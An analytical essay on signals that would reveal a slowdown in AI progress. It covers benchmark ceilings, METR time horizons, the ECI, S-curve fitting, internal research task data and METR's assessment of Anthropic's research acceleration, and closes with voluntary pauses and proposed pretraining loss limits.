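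Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* using METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

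A model that improved steadily would move quickly through the easy stretch and then seem to slow down. METR's time horizon estimates rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in early 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling every five to six months on average. They then rose to a 40-hour working week in November 2026, doubling about every four months on average. The task sets differ, so this is only a rough comparison. But growth was faster on the harder stretch, so correcting for difficulty as Fithian does would make the recent speedup larger.

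The choice of scale can still change whether progress appears to be slowing. Suppose an AI's time horizon doubles each year, from one hour to two, four and then eight, which is steady progress on a logarithmic scale. If 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% of an office's tasks are shorter than those successive horizons, the share of tasks within the horizon grows by 20, 10 and then 5 percentage points, so progress on that measure is slowing.

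The objection doesn't apply to every conclusion. If new models do no better than old ones on a sound test where scores are still well below the maximum, progress on that test has stopped, whatever scale is used. Sudden breaks in a trend are also harder to dismiss, because a smooth change of scale bends the whole curve without creating a kink.

Even a kink could come from the measurement if it occurs where one set of tests replaces another. Lewis suggests that this happened in 2024. METR's original set combined a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones that separate models more sharply, and the trend steepened at about the point where models moved from the first group to the second. Around the same time, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and reasoning, which suited reasoning models. The faster growth since then in both the ECI and time horizons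 may therefore partly reflect a shared change in the tests, so the two measures may not be independent evidence of an acceleration.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark. That fits this explanation, since WeirdML is a single test that separates models less sharply. But Epoch AI also suggests two other reasons: models have to do WeirdML without external tools, while developers have lately been training them with tools, and there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break in the trend. A change in the tests also can't explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026.

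The same problem could produce a false slowdown. If the next benchmarks covered a much wider range of difficulty, each improvement in the models would raise scores by less, and the ECI would show a slowdown unless the fitted slopes fully corrected for this. A slowdown would be convincing only if it appeared on tests that had not changed.

### Plateaus far below the ceiling

In speech recognition and object detection, scores stopped rising while they still had plenty of room to improve. Robert Fortner's 2010 essay *Rest in Peas* declared speech recognition dead. Fortner argued that accuracy on ordinary conversation had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80%, while people understood up to 98% of the words. He added that more data and computing power had not helped, and that funders had lost interest.

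The plateau ended soon after the essay came out. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a deep neural network to transcribe telephone calls and reduced the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of calls, about the same as that of professional transcribers.

The plateau in object detection was shorter. In the PASCAL VOC competition, programs had to find and label objects such as bicycles and cats in photographs. Ross Girshick and colleagues, who ended the plateau with a deep neural network in 2013, wrote that progress had been slow from 2010 to 2012. Earlier systems had reached only about 40% on the competition's measure of precision, while the new one reached 53.3%, a relative improvement of more than 30%.

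Researchers would still have seen papers reporting new records during the object detection plateau. According to Girshick and colleagues, the small gains came from combining several existing systems and from minor variations on methods that already worked. Systems became more complicated while scores hardly rose. This resembles the way each improvement in other technologies takes more resources than the last. In object detection, however, the growing complexity gave little warning of a slowdown, because scores were already flattening.

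The best evidence of when the plateaus would end came from a method that few people in either field were using, and the benchmark scores gave no hint of it. In 2009, a year before Fortner's essay, researchers at the University of Toronto got good results with deep networks on a small test of recognising speech sounds. In 2012 another Toronto team used a deep network to win ImageNet, a competition in labelling whole photographs, by a wide margin, and Girshick's system built on that network. Someone who followed only the main benchmark in each field would have missed both results until deep networks overtook the established systems.

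The observers were right that progress had slowed. Speech recognition in particular stayed well below human accuracy for a decade, long enough to matter to anyone planning a product or a career. But they mistook a limit of the method then in use for a limit of the whole field.

### Which flat scores would matter

When scores flatten near the top of a benchmark, this is almost no evidence of a slowdown (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because it happens on any successful benchmark whether or not AI is slowing. A score that stays flat with a quarter or more of the valid questions unsolved is much stronger evidence. Even then, a stall on one benchmark could reflect a weakness in a single skill, such as speech recognition, so several different kinds of test would have to stall together to indicate a general slowdown.

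Benchmark scores are coincident indicators, so they give no advance warning of a slowdown. Outsiders see one somewhat late, because companies test their models before releasing them and METR then needs at least a week or two for each evaluation.

| Signal, most informative first | Reading that would suggest a slowdown | Lead time | What can mimic it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
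| Scores well below the ceiling | The best scores on at least three different kinds of recent benchmark stay flat for a year with a quarter of the valid questions unsolved | None; weeks to months late for outsiders | Faulty questions, restrictions on tools or reasoning time, companies withholding their best models | No general plateau; Humanity's Last Exam up from 8% to 74.2% in 22 months |
| Time horizon | The doubling time over a full year exceeds eight months on an unchanged task set that still contains many unsolved tasks | None; weeks to months late for outsiders | Too few hard tasks, a new task set, poor estimates of human times | Doubling about every 3.6 months |
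| ECI | The highest score rises by less than seven points in a year, about half the recent rate | None; weeks to months late for outsiders | A shortage of hard benchmarks, new benchmarks that cover a wider range, long gaps between releases | 166 for GPT-6 Astra, up from a record of 162.5 in June |

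## Performance in real work and in AI research

Models could keep setting records on tests even as their progress at real work slows, because most test tasks are self-contained and easy to mark, and developers train models on similar ones. AI research is the most important kind of real work to watch, since slower improvement there would also delay later models.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

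*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) measures how coding agents perform on the company's own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

Three days later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared benchmark estimates with these data and with similar figures that Google had published for a Gemini 4 model. He argues that benchmark tasks are unusually clear-cut because a computer has to be able to mark them, so forecasts that extrapolate from them are far too high.

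Each of Naam's comparisons divides one time horizon by another, both at 80% success. The shorter one is the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside the company. Naam gets the longer one mainly by converting models' ECI scores into the time horizons METR would probably measure for them, and otherwise takes it from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

| Source of the longer time horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
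|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI trend for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These are far shorter than the working week that METR reports for the best models, partly because METR's figure is for 50% success. If agents complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, a logistic curve puts OpenAI's 50% horizon at roughly two hours, about a twentieth of a 40-hour week.

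The type of task probably explains much of this gap. In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an automated "research intern". It could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of a researcher's day is spent on tasks that are less well defined.

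Naam's addendum addresses three objections. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. At recent rates, time horizons double with about every five points on the index, so a five-point error in the conversion would only halve the 33-fold gap. Removing the gap would take an error of about 25 points.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best models can do. This could explain much of the roughly fourfold difference between the table's first and last rows. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's model with itself. Naam could not check Anthropic's position directly because the company has not published comparable data.

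The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the necessary data don't exist. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about half an hour instead of 12 minutes. If a fifth were impossible, OpenAI's agents would still have completed fewer than 60% of the possible tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 80% horizon would be shorter than that. The ECI estimate is more than six hours, so impossible tasks could shrink the gap a lot but wouldn't close it.

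None of this shows that progress is slowing. If the ratio stayed at 33, performance in real work would lag five doublings behind benchmark performance, or about 18 months at the current benchmark rate, but it would improve just as fast. Naam's claim about growth is more relevant. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied. If internal horizons kept doubling half as often as benchmark horizons, the ratio would exceed 100 within a year.

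Four months of data from one company is not enough to establish such a trend. The tasks may also have changed, since OpenAI's September report describes agents taking on increasingly complex work. If researchers give agents messier two-hour tasks as the agents improve, the success rate on two-hour tasks can stay flat. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to run new models on a fixed sample of old tasks.

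### Direct tests of work and judgement

According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its short research updates, project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' fixes that passed the tests in the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Passing the tests was therefore a poor guide to whether the code was good enough to use, at least in March 2026.

In November METR also tested models' judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

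These results show the current level of performance but not how fast it is changing. A score of zero is especially uninformative, because a model that produces a useful evaluation 5% of the time has a 36% chance of producing none in 20 attempts. Steady progress can also be hard to see at first, because success rates rise slowly near the bottom of a logistic curve. METR could measure a trend by repeating its tests. METR (2026) already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

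According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest, least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. That is a rise of 2.2 units in log odds, more than twice the pace on Humanity's Last Exam. Performance on messy coding work was therefore improving very quickly until at least the spring. It is still unknown whether other kinds of judgement improved as fast, and six months is a short period for this measure too.

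### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of progress at a leading developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

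METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and different choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, so that its scores understate what they can do. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

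Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. Recent internal models do not fit that account, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who see only public models could also miss a slowdown for a while, because a company whose internal progress had stalled could still release models it had finished months earlier.

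Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its result.

But readers can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers progress faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. These data would be the most useful for predicting a slowdown. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

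#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI produced about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

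Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the direct contribution of AI was smaller. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, so the extra compute is necessary for more than half of the gain. Tadepalli similarly estimates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for research compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because companies also use a lot of compute for experiments.

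The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the gain too. Tadepalli's distinction is still useful for predicting a slowdown, because if compute does contribute that much, a chip shortage could undo part of the speed-up even if AI agents kept improving.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

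Better AI speeds up AI research, which leads to even better AI. Some people expect this loop, called recursive self-improvement, to become strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. Naam (2026) argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself.

A simple series shows what this means. Suppose one improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement r times as large, which then produces a third, and so on. The total is

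1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. If r is 1 or more, the series never settles, and the loop sustains itself without outside help. Naam's estimate corresponds to an r between about 0.1 and 0.2. An initial improvement would then lead to a total gain only 11% to 25% larger than itself. Real research is more complicated than this, partly because the strength of the loop may change as AI takes over more of the work.

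Naam expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies, but says that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources and may require better AI. If so, AI agents might already be making up for the growing difficulty of research, as larger research teams did for computer chips. Progress would slow if the supply of chips or the improvement of agents faltered, because the feedback from better AI to faster research would be too weak to compensate.

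Naam published this argument in September, before METR's assessment, and also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's result is evidence against a very weak loop, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled and AI seems to have been partly responsible. But the doubling does not by itself mean that the loop is self-sustaining, because AI might raise productivity once and then not again until the next major improvement. Mowshowitz, by contrast, says a naive extrapolation suggests that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

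The next few generations of models should help decide between these views. If each increase in capability speeds up research by more than the last, the loop is getting stronger. If Anthropic's pace stays at about twice the old rate while agents do much more of the research, diminishing returns are probably offsetting the agents' help. A constant pace would not count as a slowdown, but it would remove one reason to expect further acceleration.

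### More research, but how many more discoveries?

AI researchers' output has grown much faster than estimated progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase still implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive.

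OpenAI's September report also found that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but said that overall progress would probably not increase as much. Its top researchers use agents heavily, at a cost of up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. Yet OpenAI's public scores showed no second speed-up by the spring. Some of the spending may produce gains only in later models. If it doesn't, the company would be getting less progress from each unit of research effort.

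In August, METR (2026) looked outside AI companies for evidence of faster discovery. It collected public records of new results in several fields and checked whether their growth had changed around January 2026, when it thought AI's effects might become visible. According to its summary, quoted by Human Progress, discovery had accelerated sharply for cybersecurity vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, but not dramatically for more efficient algorithms and other optimisations.

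The optimisation results are the most relevant to AI development, because better algorithms help developers get more from the same compute. But the records covered only public discoveries, and companies have good reason to keep such improvements secret. AI agents collected and analysed all the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained. There were only about seven months of data after the chosen date, so the results can't show what happened that autumn or whether discovery in mathematics or cybersecurity will keep speeding up.

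Counts of discoveries also give minor and major results equal weight. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers on the preprint server arXiv and found that the number of papers per author had risen since November 2022, mostly because co-author teams had grown. The papers did not contain more figures, tables or formal mathematical results. This suggests that the rise in output overstates the rise in discoveries, though Brand's measures could not show whether individual results had become more important.

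### What a slowdown in real work would look like

A fixed set of real tasks would provide better evidence than company averages, because the mix of work would stay the same between tests. Graders would have to apply the same standards each time, and the tasks would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement but not so hard that every model scored zero.

Growing research effort is a weaker sign of a slowdown because companies may use agents wastefully when they become cheap. It is stronger evidence when capabilities also improve more slowly, especially at several developers whose research compute is still growing. Insiders could notice falling returns from experiments before a new model came out, but outsiders would usually have to wait for test results.

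| Signal, most informative first | Reading that would suggest a slowdown | Lead time | What can mimic it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests of real work | The best models improve hardly at all for a year on an unchanged set of tasks, while still well below the professional standard | None; weeks to months late for outsiders | Inconsistent grading, faulty or impossible tasks, companies withholding their best models | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in November; fast gains on Anthropic's least clearly specified coding tasks up to May |
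| Research effort without faster progress | Research compute and agent use at least double in a year at two leading developers, while their yearly gains on the ECI fall by a third | Several months for insiders, usually none for outsiders | Wasteful use of agents, saturated benchmarks, research that has not yet reached a finished model | Anthropic improving about twice as fast as before; OpenAI's agent use growing quickly, with no second speed-up in its public scores by spring |
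| Gap between benchmark and internal time horizons | The ratio at least triples in a year at two companies on a fixed mix of tasks, and internal horizons grow more slowly than the year before | None; outsiders depend on company reports | Researchers giving agents harder tasks, errors in converting ECI scores, faster progress on tests alone | Ratios of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google; slower internal growth at OpenAI from June to October, but only four months of data |

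## How soon a slowdown would show in the data

Capability tests give no advance warning of a slowdown, and they show one late because a few months of slower growth look much like noise. Anyone who doesn't want to wait could fit an S-curve to the data so far and estimate where it levels off. The other option is to wait until new models fall clearly short of the old trend, which can take more than a year.

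### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The logistic curve is only one of many possible S-curves. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe the whole family with one equation:

growth rate of y = k × H(y)

Here y is the current level, k is the initial growth rate, and H is a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches the ceiling L. On a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L. The growth rate falls slightly from the start, and three perfect measurements would be enough to calculate the ceiling.

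But damping may start later. Suppose H stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then begins to fall. Growth is exactly exponential up to that point, so curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until y reaches 0.5. A forecaster could not tell them apart using data from before then, however much there was.

This can happen when growth passes from one group to another. The first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts, so early sales provide little information about everyone else. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics, each in a population of two groups with different immunity and incubation periods. The case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. AI progress could follow the same pattern if models first master tasks that a computer can check and then need different methods for the rest.

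Noise makes the problem worse even if the curve really is logistic. In another simulation, the researchers took five noisy measurements from before the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The first three values they measured were smaller than the typical error. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, but the researchers had assumed in advance that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, so their starting guess was already right on average.

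Fitted S-curves also tend to err in the same direction, placing the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. These errors occur together because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept moving later along with the forecast date until the real turning point arrived.

Forecasters have made this mistake with oil, repeatedly predicting that global production was about to peak while it kept rising. A paper published in July 2020 forecast that Covid-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

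Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the turning point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping is strong from the start. Knowing the ceiling independently also helps, as with a benchmark score, which cannot exceed 100%. Time horizons have no such limit.

### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons. METR had tried this too, but its curve had a turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues used 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and the formula

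h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. δ₁ sets the curve's steepness, and δ₂ sets the date of its turning point. In the best fit, that date was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

This implies a ceiling of roughly two to four and a half hours. The best models' horizons rose from about an hour in February 2025 to two and a quarter hours that August. The curve followed the data closely, with a typical error of about five minutes, so it was between those values at its turning point in early June. The turning point is at half the ceiling, so doubling those values gives the range for the ceiling.

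By the month the paper appeared, METR had estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data. Anthropic reports that METR later found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. By November 2026, the best models had reached a 40-hour working week. METR changed its tasks during this period, and the January change raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% would still bring it to seven hours at most, less than a fifth of the November figure.

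Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, which probably contributed to the low ceiling. Predicting eight minutes for a model with a four-minute horizon is an error of only four minutes. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% is an error of more than 13 minutes, which counts over ten times as much once squared. The last few models therefore determined most of the curve. METR avoids this by fitting its trend to the logarithms of the horizons.

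Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their S-curve, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the two fits minimise different errors. They also tested the curve only on the data they had used to fit it.

#### Separating base models from reasoning

The paper also proposes a second model, which separates the base model's contribution from that of reasoning:

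h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which counts as zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the version that fits best, b and r each follow an S-curve. The base curve reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

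Ge and colleagues proved that several S-curves multiplied together, each starting to slow later than the one before, can look like continuous exponential growth. Each curve stops adding to growth once it levels off, and growth ends when the last one does. Exponential growth can therefore continue only if researchers keep finding new methods as important as reasoning.

OpenAI's loss data support the first part of this account, since its base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and late 2025 while reasoning raised their scores. But the base models began improving quickly again in early 2026, and a single S-curve can't speed up again after its turning point. Time horizons also grew faster than the exponential they were forecast to fall below. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's time horizon of two and a quarter hours would have grown to about ten hours by November 2026, or 15 after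 adjusting for the January change of tasks.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that data up to 2025 could not rule out a plateau, but the data were also consistent with an acceleration, and one followed.

### Testing curves on later data

In the comparison it published in April 2026, Epoch AI avoided one of these problems by judging each curve on models released after those used to fit it. It tested eight curves:

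- a straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others
- a line with at most one kink
- five curves that can only become steeper as they rise, including an exponential and a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity at a finite date

Epoch AI applied these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later scores. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average prediction error over the following six months.

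With so few models, one unusual result could decide which curve ranked first. Epoch AI therefore repeated the ranking with individual models or short stretches of data left out. It counted any other curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best.

On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence for acceleration is strong but the future growth rate remains uncertain. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best, perhaps because the test has a short record and tight restrictions, such as a limit of five attempts.

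Separating reasoning models from other models also benefited from hindsight. In June 2024, nobody outside the companies could have known that a separate trend line for reasoning models would be useful. If progress slows, observers also won't know at first which models belong on the slower trend line.

#### Using the procedure to find a slowdown

Epoch AI was looking for acceleration, so most of its curves cannot represent a slowdown. Only the kinked line and the two separate lines could become flatter. Anyone using the method to look for a slowdown should add curves that bend downwards, such as a logistic curve.

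First, new models would repeatedly score below what the straight line predicts. A line that bends to a flatter slope would then start to predict later models better than the straight line, even with any one model left out. If it takes three months to get enough models to estimate the new slope and another six to check its predictions, confirming a slowdown would take at least nine months after it begins. Checking only three months of predictions would shorten this to six months but make a false alarm more likely.

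The choice of dataset matters even more. One of Epoch AI's datasets includes a model only if it beats all earlier ones, so during a complete stall it would gain no new points to fit a trend to. Another carries the best score forward each day, so a stall would appear as a flat line. A third includes all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even if they set no record. The second and third would be better for detecting a slowdown.

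### How long the wait would be

Suppose the doubling time of time horizons rises from four months to eight. After t months, the old trend would have produced t/4 doublings and the new one produces t/8, so models fall short by t/8 doublings. After eight months, the shortfall is one doubling, so the best model has half the expected horizon.

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a width of 3.6 doublings, or about 1.8 doublings on either side of the estimate. If later estimates are equally uncertain, a single model's result would stand out once the shortfall from the old trend, t/8 doublings after t months, reaches 1.8. That would take about 15 months, by which time the old trend would predict a 12-fold increase and the true increase would be about 3.5-fold.

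Even 15 months is somewhat optimistic. The interval extends further above the central estimate of 12 hours than below it, and the upper part matters here because a model with a low estimate might really be on the old trend. That part spans almost 2.5 doublings, which would make the wait about 20 months. Random error could also push the estimate either way, so a model whose true shortfall equals the margin of error has only an even chance of appearing outside it.

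Results from several models shorten the wait. With models released t₁, t₂ and so on months after the break, a fitted line reveals this slowdown once

√(t₁² + t₂² + …) ≥ 14.6

Detecting the slowdown from a single model would take 14.6 months. With one new model a month, the wait falls to nine months. Later models count for more because their shortfall is larger, so each model is weighted by the square of the months since the slowdown began. These squares add up to 204 after eight months and 285 after nine, and the threshold is 213, the square of 14.6. The same calculation gives the waits for other slowdowns from a four-month doubling time.

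| New doubling time | Wait with one model | Wait with a new model every month | Wait with monthly models and intervals half as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 36 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 22 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | 15 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| No further growth | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |

Testing two models a month instead of one would shorten the nine-month wait only to seven months. Halving the width of the intervals would shorten it to five, so adding hard tasks that separate the best models is more useful than testing more models. However, measurements may be getting less precise. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of METR's November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

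These waits apply only if the observer knows the old trend and the date of the break, and if errors for different models are independent. In practice, the break could have happened at any time, and models tested on the same few hard tasks share some of their errors. Real waits would therefore usually be longer.

Publication adds further delay. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date the break in OpenAI's loss to February 2026, but outsiders could not see it until the company published the figures nine months later. METR dates Anthropic's speed-up to October 2025 and published its assessment 13 months later. OpenAI and Anthropic had much of the evidence earlier.

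### Gaps between releases and hidden models

These calculations treat a model's release date as the date when the company achieved its capabilities. This works reasonably well if the delay between the two is constant, because a steady delay of three months moves the whole trend three months later without changing its slope. But a growing delay makes progress look slower than it is. If the delay grows from three months to nine over a year, outsiders see only six months of progress in that year, and a true doubling time of four months appears to be eight.

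This could already be starting. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused some model launches as a safety measure. Plotting models by the date they finished training would remove the distortion, but companies rarely publish those dates. Which version of a model the evaluators use matters less. dprkay found two internal Anthropic models that seemed to be other versions of public ones, and their scores differed from the public ones by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

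Uneven release dates can also look like a slowdown. Suppose a record-setting model appears every six months while the underlying doubling time stays at four months. Just before each release, the public record is 1.5 doublings behind the trend. A real slowdown to an eight-month doubling time would take a year to produce the same shortfall. Observers should therefore compare models on their release dates and not treat the wait for the next one as evidence of a slowdown. A burst of small releases can likewise look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing a line between successive records and measuring progress along it day by day.

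Large jumps make the choice of starting date important. According to the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Claude Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress in two months, which put it about six months ahead of the old trend. If no better model had appeared for the next six months, someone measuring from its release would have seen no progress, even though AI would still have been on the old trend at the end of that period.

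Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, but said it could not publish the details that would best support this. Redaction also limited METR's assessment of the company, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on the missing material. An evaluator with the same rights could presumably report that progress had slowed even if the company withheld the supporting data. Without an evaluator, outsiders would have to interpret the company's silence, and companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about both breakthroughs and disappointments.

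### When companies choose to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, but added that progress would still seem fast. On 30 November Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to protect the model's parameters better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said in the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

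Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect on capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the group's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the next model can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

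Neither effect would be visible in time horizons. If Anthropic really lost six weeks, its next model would have a horizon about a fifth shorter than planned, and a loss of two to three days would shorten it by less than 2%. Both changes are much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, whose interval allowed for an error of about 3.5-fold in either direction. The delay could still show in release dates, where the longer gap could be mistaken for a technical problem.

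Repeated delays have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule while AI takes over its own development would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed legislation with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects to postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

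How soon such a rule would show in the data depends on how much work has to wait. Suppose AI does all the research, each generation of models takes four months and doubles the time horizon, and a 60-day rule adds the full 60 days to each generation. The doubling time would rise from four months to six, which would show in monthly results after 11 months. Under the same assumptions, a 14-day rule would raise the doubling time only to about four and a half months, which would take almost two years to show. Both cases overstate the effect, since people and older models can keep working during the wait.

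#### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on pretraining loss, which is one of the signposts. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would commit not to go below an agreed loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. If companies followed the plan, pretraining loss would fall to the limit and stay there. A flat loss would then be evidence that the agreement was working, not that pretraining had stopped helping.

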